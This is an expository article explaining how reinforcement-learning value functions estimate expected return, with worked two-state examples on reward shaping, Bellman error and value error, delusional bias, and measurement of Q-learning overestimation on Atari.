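# Reading learned value functions as expected return, and testing whether they track changes in state

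## Returns, policies and what a value estimate claims

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the rewards that follow its actions. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a chess position or the current readings of a robot's joints. It picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has chosen to measure success. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. A policy can be random, for instance going left 70% of the time and right otherwise. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game of chess.

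Many agents also learn a function that scores states or actions. Designers intend the score to equal the agent's expected future reward. People who study trained agents often read it that way, taking a high score to mean a good position and a falling score to mean trouble. Whether this reading is justified depends on how the agent learned the score and what they want to conclude from it.

The quantity behind the score is the return, the sum of rewards from time t until the episode ends:

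Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, shows its effect with a corridor of three squares and a goal worth 1 at one end. With γ = 0, only the final move into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, distance doesn't affect the score, so both directions from the middle square score the same and the agent can't use the scores to choose between them. With γ = 0.9, the moves towards the goal score 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route.

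Two functions average the return over everything that chance may do. The state value V is the expected return from a state when the agent follows policy π. The Q-value is the expected return when the agent first takes a given action and follows π only afterwards:

Vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Qπ(s, a) = Eπ[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

V is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. An action's advantage is Q − V. A value estimate is a trained model's output for V or Q, and it may be far from the true expected return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value as the first of several practical pitfalls, since reward is what arrives at one step and value is a forecast of all the reward to come. That forecast is of the reward as the designer wrote it, so if the reward is badly written, even a perfect value estimate will not measure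 what the designer wanted.

### A two-state example

In state A the agent has two actions. "Safe" pays 1 and ends the episode. "Risky" pays nothing at once. With probability 0.5 it leads to state B, and otherwise the episode ends with nothing. At B the best action pays 4 and any other action pays 0. The discount factor is 0.9. Under best play B is worth 4, so

Q(A, risky) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8,

while Q(A, safe) = 1. Now change only the policy at B, so that it picks a wrong action a quarter of the time. B is then worth 3, and

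Q(A, risky) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35.

Both numbers are correct, each for its own policy. A Q-value is defined only for a given policy, the one that acts after the first action. That policy can change which action is better at A. If it errs at B half the time, the risky action is worth 0.9 and the safe one is better. The two actions are equally good when the error rate is 4/9. The discount factor also affects the comparison. At γ = 0.5, with best play, both actions are worth 1.

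Over long horizons, two policies can have very different values. Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values*, tested learning rules on a problem with four states and up to 18 actions, where one action gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and every action leads to a random state. With 18 actions and γ = 0.99, the true value of every state is about 5.6 under a policy that picks actions at random and 100 under one that always picks the rewarded action.

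### How agents learn the numbers

An agent observes single outcomes rather than their expectation. The risky action has an expected return of 1.35, but each time the agent takes it, the return is either 3.6 (4 after discounting) or 0.

The simplest remedy, Monte Carlo estimation, waits for each episode to end and averages the complete returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a first-visit version, in which each episode contributes only the return that followed its first visit to a state. An agent that errs a quarter of the time at B collects 3.6 in 37.5% of its risky episodes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1.35. The method therefore estimates the value of the policy the agent actually followed, including its mistakes. However, the estimates are noisy. A single return in this example has a standard deviation of about 1.74, so even 100 risky episodes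 leave a standard error of 0.17, and the answers 1.35 and 1.8 differ by only 0.45.

SARSA does not wait for the end. It belongs to the family of temporal-difference (TD) methods, which adjust an estimate after each step by looking at the estimate for the next one. Its name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, and its rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

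where η is the learning rate, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the agent will take there. The bracket is the TD residual. Because the target contains another estimate, researchers call this bootstrapping. Suppose the estimates at B are already correct. On reaching B, the agent's target for the risky action is 3.6 three times in four and 0 the fourth time. Counting the half of the episodes that end early, the average is again 1.35. SARSA estimates the policy that the agent is currently following, random exploration and all. That policy usually changes during training, and Murphy gives the conditions under which, as exploration fades away, the estimates settle on the values of best play.

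Q-learning changes one term. In place of the action that the agent will take next, it uses the action with the highest current score:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

At B the update target is now 3.6 whatever the agent does afterwards, so the estimate for the risky action approaches 1.8 even though the agent collects 1.35 on average. Daley and colleagues call the policy that generates the data the behaviour policy, and the policy whose value the method estimates the target policy. Q-learning's target policy is optimal play, though taking a maximum over noisy scores tends to push the estimates too high. In a textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, loses 1 per step and 100 per fall, and moves at random one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the short path along the edge, but its agent sometimes falls because it is still exploring. SARSA's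 values include the falls, so its agent takes a longer path and earns more during training. Q-learning's estimates would be too high compared with its exploring agent's returns, although the learning had worked as intended.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy directly and uses values as an aid. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular methods that learn from the current policy's own data. An actor network holds the policy and a critic network outputs V(s), though the two may share parameters. In each round, the current policy runs for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then builds advantage estimates from the TD residuals, shifts the actor towards actions with positive advantage, and fits the critic to a target by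 squared error. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026), for example, uses a bootstrapped return as the target. The critic therefore estimates the value of the policy that collected the latest batch, and the actor has already changed slightly by the time the fit is finished.

In the two-state example, a critic without any Q-values can still inform the choice of action. If the agent picks safe and risky equally often and errs a quarter of the time at B, then V(A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.35 = 1.175 and V(B) = 3. After the risky action, reaching B gives a residual of 0.9 × 3 − 1.175 = 1.525, and ending with no reward gives −1.175. The average is 0.175, which equals the advantage of the risky action. But the critic's output at A, 1.175, does not by itself show which action is better.

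The learning rule determines which policy's value the training aims to estimate, but it does not guarantee that the estimate converges to that value. The standard convergence proofs for SARSA and Q-learning apply to tables with a separate entry for each state-action pair. A neural network shares its parameters across states, and Murphy warns that TD learning can then diverge. Bista lists the assumption that convergence carries over from tables to networks as another common pitfall.

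### Number, ordering and change

Someone who reads 1.8 off a trained model for the risky action may draw any of three conclusions. The first is that the number is right, so the average return is about 1.8. The second is that the ordering is right, so the risky action is better than the safe one, or B is a better state than A. The third is that the change is right, so when the true expected return rises or falls during an episode, the estimate moves in the same direction and by about the same amount. If the estimate equalled the true value everywhere, all three would hold. Otherwise, some can hold while others fail, as these invented estimates for the example under best play show.

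| Estimates | Q(A, safe) | Q(A, risky) | V(B) | Number | Ordering at A | Change from risky at A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 1.8 | 4 | right | right | +2.2 |
| Everything 9 too high | 10 | 10.8 | 13 | wrong | right | right (+2.2) |
| Safe overrated | 2 | 1.8 | 4 | wrong for safe | wrong | right (+2.2) |
| Blind to B | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | right at A only | right | wrong (0) |

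An agent whose estimates are all 9 too high still plays perfectly, because its choice depends only on the differences between them. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), an article on a backgammon program that learned by TD, discusses this under the heading "Absolute Accuracy vs. Relative Accuracy". Designers sometimes shift the numbers on purpose. In potential-based reward shaping, which Murphy describes, they speed up learning by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. If Φ is 1 at A and 0 elsewhere, the true Q-values at A become 0 and 0.8. The gap between the actions is still 0.8, but the rise from A to B is now 3.2. Anyone who reads such a critic as a forecast of the original reward therefore gets both the value and its change wrong.

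When the value estimate for the safe action is too high, the estimates along a risky episode are still correct, because that episode never takes the safe action. Observing more risky episodes therefore cannot reveal the error. If the agent chose its own actions, it would choose the safe one and lose 0.8 in expected return.

Nearly correct estimates can also put two actions in the wrong order when their values are close. If the policy errs at B 40% of the time, the risky action is worth 1.08 and the safe one 1.00. Estimates of 1.00 for risky and 1.05 for safe are off by 0.08 and 0.05, yet they reverse the order. Choosing the action with the higher estimate still loses little return, because the loss can never exceed the sum of the two errors.

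A value estimate can be right on average and still fail to track changes in state. Suppose that B comes in two equally common versions, an easy one with value 4, where the policy never errs, and a hard one with value 2, where it errs half the time. A critic that outputs 3 for both is right on average, and its resulting estimate of 1.35 for the risky action still ranks the actions at A correctly. But if a hard B became easy in the middle of an episode, the expected return would double while the estimate stayed at 3. If the agent can't observe which version it is in, 3 is the best estimate available. Otherwise, the critic has failed to use information it had.

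Judging a change also requires knowing how far the true value should have moved, and with discounting it moves even when the agent learns nothing new. Just after the agent chooses the risky action, the expected return is 1.8. One step later, the average over the two outcomes is 2 because the reward is a step closer. The rise from 1.8 to 4 on reaching B therefore consists of 0.2 from the passage of time and 2 from good luck. The TD residual removes the effect of time. It is 0.9 × 4 − 1.8 = 1.8 when the agent reaches B and −1.8 when the episode ends with nothing, which averages to zero. Exact values give residuals that average to zero from every state under the policy in question, and with γ below 1 only exact values do. Luck can still make a single residual large, so a sudden jump in the estimate is not evidence of a mistake.

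## What a Q-value determines and what it leaves open

So far, the agent in the two-state example has trained on the reward exactly as its designer wrote it. Many training methods change that reward, or deliberately lower some value estimates, so that the agent learns faster or makes fewer serious mistakes. The estimates then approximate something other than the expected return under the original reward. The difference can be large, and it can reverse the ranking of two actions even when training has worked perfectly.

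### Values under a changed objective

Designers who train one program on many Atari games often clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, because raw scores differ greatly between games. In the two-state example, clipping turns the reward of 4 at B into 1. With the clipped reward, the correct value under best play is Q(A, risky) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45, so the safe action, still worth 1, becomes the better one.

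Other methods add an entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring. Entropy measures how random the policy's choice is, and the agent receives α times the entropy at every later state on top of the reward. Suppose B has two actions, with rewards 4 and 0, and α is 4. The policy that maximizes reward plus bonus picks the better action 73% of the time. B is then worth 5.25, with 2.92 from reward and 2.33 from the bonus, and Q(A, risky) is 2.36. Without the bonus, the risky action is worth 1.8 under best play and 1.32 under this policy. The bonus can also reverse the ordering of actions. If both actions at B had zero reward, the bonus alone would make B worth 4 ln 2 = 2.77 and the risky action worth 1.25, more than the safe action's 1. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a closely related term, α log π(a|s), can change which action is best because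 it depends on the action at each step and so doesn't cancel over an episode. PPO implementations usually put the entropy bonus in the actor's training loss and leave it out of the critic's target, so their critics still estimate return from reward alone.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past data, so it can't try an overrated action and find out that it is bad. Some offline methods therefore lower the estimates for actions that are rare in the log. If the log contains few examples of the risky action and the penalty is 1, the estimate for that action falls to 0.8 and the safe action ranks first. A low estimate from such a critic may reflect a poor expected return or a lack of examples, and you can't tell which from the number alone.

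Even the discount factor γ may not be part of the designer's goal. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) aimed to maximise total undiscounted reward and used γ only to reduce noise in training. They note that γ largely determines the scale of the value function. For an agent that earns a reward of 1 per step indefinitely, an exact critic outputs 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

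Multiplying every reward by 10 makes every value ten times larger and doesn't change their order. Subtracting 2 from every reward can change the order, because a risky episode can last one step longer than a safe one and so have 2 subtracted twice. The safe action's value falls to −1 and the risky action's to −2 + 0.45 × 2 = −1.1, so the safe action now ranks higher.

| Training objective | Q(A, safe) | Q(A, risky) | Preferred action |
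|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 1.8 | risky |
| Rewards clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.45 | safe |
| Entropy bonus with α = 4 | 1 | 2.36 | risky |
| Penalty of 1 on the rare action | 1 | 0.8 | safe |
| 2 subtracted from every reward | −1 | −1.1 | safe |
| Potential-based shaping, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 | 0 | 0.8 | risky |

### Why potential-based shaping keeps the order of actions

Extra rewards meant to guide an agent can teach it unwanted behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

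Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the potential-based form described earlier avoids this flaw. With Φ as the potential, the extra rewards γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) over an episode of T steps add up to

Σₖ γᵏ[γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with k running from 0 to T − 1.

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, and cancels. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence that term, because it depends only on where the agent starts. For every policy π, therefore,

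Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s),

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order and their advantages stay the same.

In the table's last row, the safe action earns 1 − 1 = 0. The risky action earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 if it leads to B and −1 if it ends the episode. The best action at B now earns 4 − 2 = 2. The risky action's value is therefore 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.9 × 2) − 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, so the gap between the two actions is still 0.8.

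Shaping does not preserve the order of states, however. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 3, the shaped value is 1.8 at A and 1 at B, so the better state has the lower value. The optimal value function, with Φ(A) = 1.8 and Φ(B) = 4, is an even more misleading potential because it makes the shaped value zero in every state. A perfectly trained critic then outputs 0 at both A and B, and its value trace, the sequence of estimates along an episode, stays flat while the expected original return rises from 1.8 to 4.

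Shaping with a potential Φ doesn't change the TD residual, because the potentials cancel for any Φ. When the agent reaches B, for example, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 4 − 1.8 = 1.8 and both value estimates are 0, so the residual is 1.8, the same as without shaping. Someone who suspects shaping can therefore still use residuals and advantages.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) uses an example to show why the potential must be zero where episodes end. An agent chooses between two final states, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and one worth 100 with a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse state gets the larger shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates it, apart from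 rescaling the reward, the potential-based form is the only additive one that preserves the best policies without further assumptions about the environment.

The agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the offset either. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose Q-values start at Φ. Bahrpeyma explains that the two Q-tables always differ by Φ(s), but the agents act alike if they pick the action with the highest Q-value, with or without a fixed rate of random exploration. Only one table ends up holding expected returns of the original reward. The proof covers tables, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it carries over to neural networks.

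### Correct values move only on news

The return obeys Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Averaging both sides over everything that can happen after state s gives the Bellman equation,

Vπ(s) = Eπ[rₜ₊₁ + γVπ(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s],

and moving Vπ(s) to the other side explains why the TD residuals of exact values average zero from every state. After the risky action, nothing in state A helps to predict whether the residual will be +1.8 or −1.8. If something did, such as a visible coin that had already landed, it would be part of the state, and the correct value at A would already reflect it.

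Jia and Zhou (2021) build their analysis in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* on this property. They add the reward collected so far to the value of what remains, and the sum is a martingale, a quantity whose expected future level always equals its present one. Discounted back to the start, the sum in the example is 1.8 at A, then either 3.6 at B or 0 if the episode ends. Collecting the 4 at B doesn't change the sum, because the agent already expected it.

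A predictable residual is therefore evidence of error. Suppose a critic outputs 2.5 at A and the correct 4 at B. Its residuals are 1.1 and −2.5, which average −0.7, and lowering the estimate at A by 0.7 gives the correct 1.8. However, averaging residuals across different situations can hide errors. The previous section described a critic that outputs 3 at B whether B is easy and worth 4 or hard and worth 2. Its residuals average +1 in the easy version, −1 in the hard one and zero overall. Sorting them by version exposes the error, but sorting them by predicted value, the basis of the condition in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), does not. Jia and Zhou state the general requirement that the residual, multiplied by any function of what was known before the step, must average zero.

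Some residuals are predictable even when the value estimate is correct. If V(B) = 4 is the correct value under best play, but an exploring agent errs a quarter of the time, the residuals at B average −1. Schulman and colleagues show that, with a state-value critic, the residuals following a particular action average to that action's advantage, so residuals average zero only over the policy's own mix of actions. Selecting episodes by outcome also biases the average, since every risky episode that reached B had a residual of +1.8.

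Choosing the critic with the smallest average squared residual does not work. In risky episodes under best play, correct values give a squared residual of 3.24 at A every time and 0 at B. A critic that outputs 1.28 at A and 2.85 at B lowers the expected total per episode from 3.24 to 2.31. It makes the surprises at A, good and bad, look smaller, but its value for B is wrong, since B always yields 4. Jia and Zhou prove that, in continuous time, minimising the squared TD residual likewise leads to the function whose running forecast moves least, which in a random environment is generally not the true value function.

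Ideally, one would square the average residual for a given state and action, called the Bellman error. Estimating this square directly takes two independent next steps from the same state, but a log normally holds only one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the double-sampling problem and notes that no one can estimate the expected squared Bellman error from such data without further assumptions. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) summarises a further result, from Sutton and Barto's textbook, for agents that see only some features of the state. The textbook constructs environments that produce indistinguishable features and rewards but have different Bellman errors and different value errors, which are the gaps between estimated and true values. The function with the smallest Bellman error can also differ between these environments, so no amount of data would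 identify it.

### Small Bellman errors with large value errors

Even an exactly known Bellman error says little about the size of the value error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain why with one line of algebra. Write Δ for the value error and ε for the Bellman error, with the sign chosen so that an estimate above its target counts as positive. Then

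ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)].

Value errors of the same sign at neighbouring steps largely cancel in the Bellman error. If γ is 0.99 and every estimate in an unending task is 100 too high, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. Estimates that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also have an average absolute Bellman error of 1, though the first set is a hundred times less accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that at this discount an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

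When data is missing, even that limit no longer holds. Suppose a log of the two-state example contains only the first step of each risky episode. Estimates of 18 for the risky action and 40 for B give zero Bellman error on the whole log, because 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18, yet both are ten times too high. Multiplying both by a thousand would still give zero error. A single record from B would reveal the mistake, because the episode ends there with a reward of 4 and the target includes no further estimate.

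To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on five simulated robot tasks. The environments and target policies had no randomness, so the TD residual and the Bellman error had the same size and the double-sampling problem did not arise. They obtained reference values by running the target policy. One training method, Bellman residual minimisation, adjusts the current and next estimates together to shrink the squared residual. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the next estimate fixed for a while and moves only the current one towards the target. The Humanoid results show how far Bellman error and value error can diverge. Value errors are fractions of the average true value, and the noise level describes how much the behaviour policy departed from the target policy.

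| Training data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy's own data | Residual minimisation | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Target policy's own data | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noise level 0.1 | Residual minimisation | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Noise level 0.1 | Fitted Q-evaluation | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Noise level 0.5 | Residual minimisation | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Noise level 0.5 | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 0.10 |

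On every noisy dataset in all five tasks, fitted Q-evaluation had a larger Bellman error than residual minimisation but a smaller value error. At noise level 0.1, its estimates were off by 3% of the average true value, compared with 69% for residual minimisation. Residual minimisation can satisfy the Bellman equation by changing its estimate for the next state and action, and if the log doesn't record what followed them, no data corrects that estimate.

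When Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics from a single training method on the target policy's own data, Bellman error and value error correlated strongly, probably because those critics were biased in similar ways. A falling Bellman error within one such training run is therefore some sign of progress, but comparing Bellman errors between methods tells us little about their value errors.

The signs of the residuals are informative as well as their sizes. Over a complete episode, the discounted sum of the residuals equals the return minus the first value estimate, an identity that Schulman and colleagues use to build advantage estimates. A constant bias in the value estimates that barely shows at each step therefore adds up to its full size over the episode. But computing this sum requires complete episodes from the policy being evaluated, and with those one could compare the estimate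 with the returns directly.

### Many futures behind one number

Even if every Q-value is exactly right, the Q-values don't show what future the agent expects. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) state as a theorem that when several optimal policies exist, no method can recover the agent's expected future from its values after training. They call this obstacle value ambiguity.

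Their proof uses a short chain without discounting. From the start s₀, action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂, both with no reward. At s₁, a₀ gives a reward of 2 and a₁ gives 1. At s₂, a₀ gives 1 and a₁ gives 2. Both actions at s₀ are therefore worth 2, and one optimal policy goes through s₁ while another goes through s₂. The value of s₀ is 2 in either case, so it doesn't determine which path the agent will take. Yau and colleagues conclude that this also rules out explaining an agent with a model that has learned to predict behaviour from other agents with similar Q-values.

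The tie in this example exists only at s₀. Given the first action, the rules of the environment determine the next state, and the Q-values there identify the better action. The rule for breaking ties would settle the choice at s₀. The theorem therefore limits what one can infer from values alone. Someone who has the policy and a simulator can run the policy from s₀ many times and count where it goes, even if there are ties.

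The problem extends beyond the theorem, because a single Q-value is ambiguous even when the optimal policy is unique. In the two-state example, the risky action is worth 1.8 because it offers an even chance of a reward of 4 one step later. An action that was certain to lead to a reward of 2 one step later would also be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Since different sets of outcomes can have the same average, a rise in value could mean that success is more likely, that the reward is larger, or that it comes sooner.

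Yau and colleagues regard forward simulation as only a partial answer, because they want to know which experience produced the estimate. They compare two blackjack agents, one well trained and one trained on a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent had learned to overestimate how often taking another card would make it go bust, and it stopped drawing early. Simulating the real game shows how often a card actually leads to a bust, but that frequency doesn't explain the agent's low Q-value. Simulation is therefore enough to predict what the agent will do, but it may not explain why the agent's estimate differs from what will happen. To keep that information, Yau and colleagues record the agent's expected future states during training, in what they call belief maps.

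### Values that no available policy can earn

Running the policy forward assumes that the Q-values belong to some policy the agent could follow. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier show in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018) that this assumption can fail when an approximator such as a neural network replaces the table. Each Q-learning update uses the highest-scoring action at the next state, regardless of which actions other updates use at other states. But all the scores come from one set of parameters, and there may be no setting of those parameters that ranks all those actions first at once. Lu and colleagues call the resulting error delusional bias.

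The example has four states in a row and no discounting. Action a₂ moves the agent to the next state, and taking it at the last state, s₄, gives a reward of 2. Action a₁ ends the episode, but at the first state, s₁, it also gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of jumping to s₄ instead of ending. The best policy always takes a₂, for a return of 2. But the approximator has only two parameters. Its value for a₂ is 0.8θ₁ at s₂ and −θ₁ at s₃, and its value for a₁ is 0 at both. The agent takes a₂ at s₂ only if θ₁ is positive and at s₃ only if θ₁ is negative, so it can't take a₂ at both. The best policy it can express takes a₁ at s₁ and a₂ at s₄, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

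Q-learning finds neither plan. When the agent explores half the time, Q-learning settles at about θ₁ = −0.235 and θ₂ = 0.279, where θ₂ is the score of a₁ at both s₁ and s₄. The agent then takes a₁ at s₄ too and earns 0.3, so its estimate of 0.279 at s₁ is nearly right, but only by coincidence. At s₄ the stored scores are 0.279 for an action that yields nothing and 0.235 for an action that yields 2. If the agent instead trains on batches from s₄ back to s₁, the estimate for a₂ at s₁ can approach 2, which is the value of the walk the agent can't make.

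This error differs from the overestimates that come from taking a maximum over noisy scores, because it occurs even with unlimited data. Lu and colleagues argue that a larger network doesn't remove it in principle, since no approximator of finite capacity can represent every combination of choices. They also describe a side effect called the discounting paradox, in which an agent trained with one discount factor gets a higher return under a second discount factor than an agent trained with the second. In an extreme case, training with γ = 0 yields more undiscounted reward than training with γ = 1. A designer who picks γ by performance may therefore end up with a critic that estimates return over a different horizon from the one the designer cares about.

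The effect of delusional bias on large networks is less certain. In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) added a penalty that discourages a Q-network from ranking other actions above those assumed in its earlier training targets. The penalty raised scores in a variety of Atari games, sometimes by a large amount, and the researchers conclude that the bias does arise in practice. This evidence is indirect, because such a penalty may also raise scores by making training steadier.

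Methods that learn only from the current policy avoid the maximum in Q-learning's target, but their estimates may describe a policy that the next update replaces. According to *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020), SARSA with an approximator can switch back and forth between policies indefinitely, and so can methods that evaluate each policy with complete Monte Carlo returns.

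## Value estimates compared with played-out returns in games and control

Anyone who can run the policy can check a value estimate directly. They put the environment in state s, take action a, follow the policy until the episode ends and record the discounted return. After n such runs, they subtract the average return, the Monte Carlo value, from the estimate:

bias(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − (1/n) Σᵢ Gᵢ

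Q̂ is the critic's output and Gᵢ is the return of run i. A positive bias means the critic overestimates the return. Unlike the Bellman error, the difference between Q̂ and Gᵢ can't shrink just because neighbouring estimates share the same mistake.

The average return over n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single return, 1.74 in the earlier Monte Carlo example. *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (2021) uses 20 runs per state-action pair, which would give a standard error of 0.39 with that σ. Detecting a bias of 0.1 at two standard errors would require about 1,200 runs.

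Most researchers therefore spread their runs over many states and report the average bias. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) tracked 1,000 state-action pairs with three runs each. Researchers can use less compute by playing whole episodes and comparing the estimate at every step with the return that followed. These returns overlap, so an episode of 1,000 steps gives far fewer than 1,000 independent checks.

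In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) divide the bias by the size of the average return so that it can be compared across stages of training. They also report how much the bias varies between state-action pairs, because large errors in both directions can average out to nearly zero. With one return per pair, however, this spread includes the random variation in the returns, so even an exact critic would have a spread of 1.74 for the risky action.

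### Choosing the right reference

The runs used to check a critic must follow the policy it is meant to evaluate. *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory* (2021) compared stored returns from earlier in training with returns from fresh runs of the current policy. The stored returns were lower because the earlier policies were worse, so using them as the reference would have exaggerated the critic's overestimation.

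The returns must also use the same rewards as the training objective. With the entropy bonus from the earlier example, an exact critic outputs 2.36 for the risky action, while the rewards alone average 1.32. A test that left out the bonus would wrongly show the critic overestimating by 1.04.

Time limits cause a similar false alarm. The agent that earns 1 per step indefinitely has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If the simulator stops the episode after 100 more steps, the recorded return is only 63, and an exact critic seems to overestimate by 37. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (Kuznetsov, Grishin et al., 2021) discards states with fewer than k recorded rewards after them. For the other states, it adds the discounted sum of the next k rewards to the critic's own discounted estimate for the state k steps later. This puts some of the critic's error into the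 reference. If every estimate is too high by b, the test measures only (1 − γᵏ)b, which is 63% of the bias when γ = 0.99 and k = 100.

The result also depends on which states are tested. A replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience, contains states that the current policy no longer reaches. Fresh episodes avoid this, but they test only the actions that the policy picks. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high, so the test can show overestimation even if the estimates are right on average over all actions.

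### Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

Suppose a state has two actions, both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four equally likely cases and −1 in the fourth. Its expected value is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, although each estimate is right on average.

Q-learning uses this maximum in its targets. Let both actions lead back to the same state without reward, let γ be 0.9, and let fresh noise of the same size enter every backup, that is, every update towards a bootstrapped target. The first backup gives an average target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The second starts from estimates that are already 0.45 too high and gives 0.9 × (0.45 + 0.5) = 0.855. The bias b stops growing when

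b = 0.9(b + 0.5), so b = 4.5.

At γ = 0.99 it would reach 49.5. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes a simulation of this kind that adds zero-mean noise to the estimates inside the targets. Q-learning learned faster than SARSA but settled above the optimal values. SARSA's target takes no maximum, so zero-mean noise adds no bias to it.

The bias is largest when the actions are equally good. If the second action is worth −1, the expected maximum falls to 0.25, and if it is worth −2, errors of this size cause no bias. The bias also grows with the number of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that for m equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the expected maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1). This is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for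 the 18 actions in the full Atari set.

Errors that aren't random can also cause overestimation. In a second demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a few states. The sampled states differed from action to action, so the ten curves differed too, and the maximum across them was above the true value at almost every state. A more flexible polynomial fitted the sampled values better but made the overestimation worse between the sampled states.

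Neural networks can add to the bias by generalising from one state to the next. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes such a feedback loop in the Atari game *Alien*. When an action earns a reward, training raises the action's estimated value in that state and, through generalisation, in the next state too. The maximum over the next state's action values then tends to select the same action, which raises the target for the first state again.

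### Measurements on Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, a Q-learning program that plays Atari games from the screen image. They trained it separately on 49 games, for 200 million frames each. At regular intervals during training, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps, took its highest value estimate in each state, and averaged these estimates. After training, they played the best policy found and averaged the discounted return from every state it visited. DQN overestimated the return in all 49 games. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, the estimates grew so much that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the scores fell as the estimates rose.

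A weakness of this design, as *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) points out, is that it compares estimates made during training with the returns of a policy obtained after training. The estimates and returns belong to the same policy only at the end of the curve, and not always there, because the best policy may come from an earlier point. Where DQN's play had deteriorated, the returns used were probably higher than the final network could earn, so the measured gap would understate the overestimation.

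Double DQN, the remedy that van Hasselt and colleagues tested, separates choosing an action from estimating its value. The current network chooses the next action, and the target network, an older copy that DQN already keeps, estimates that action's value. The estimates came much closer to the returns. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

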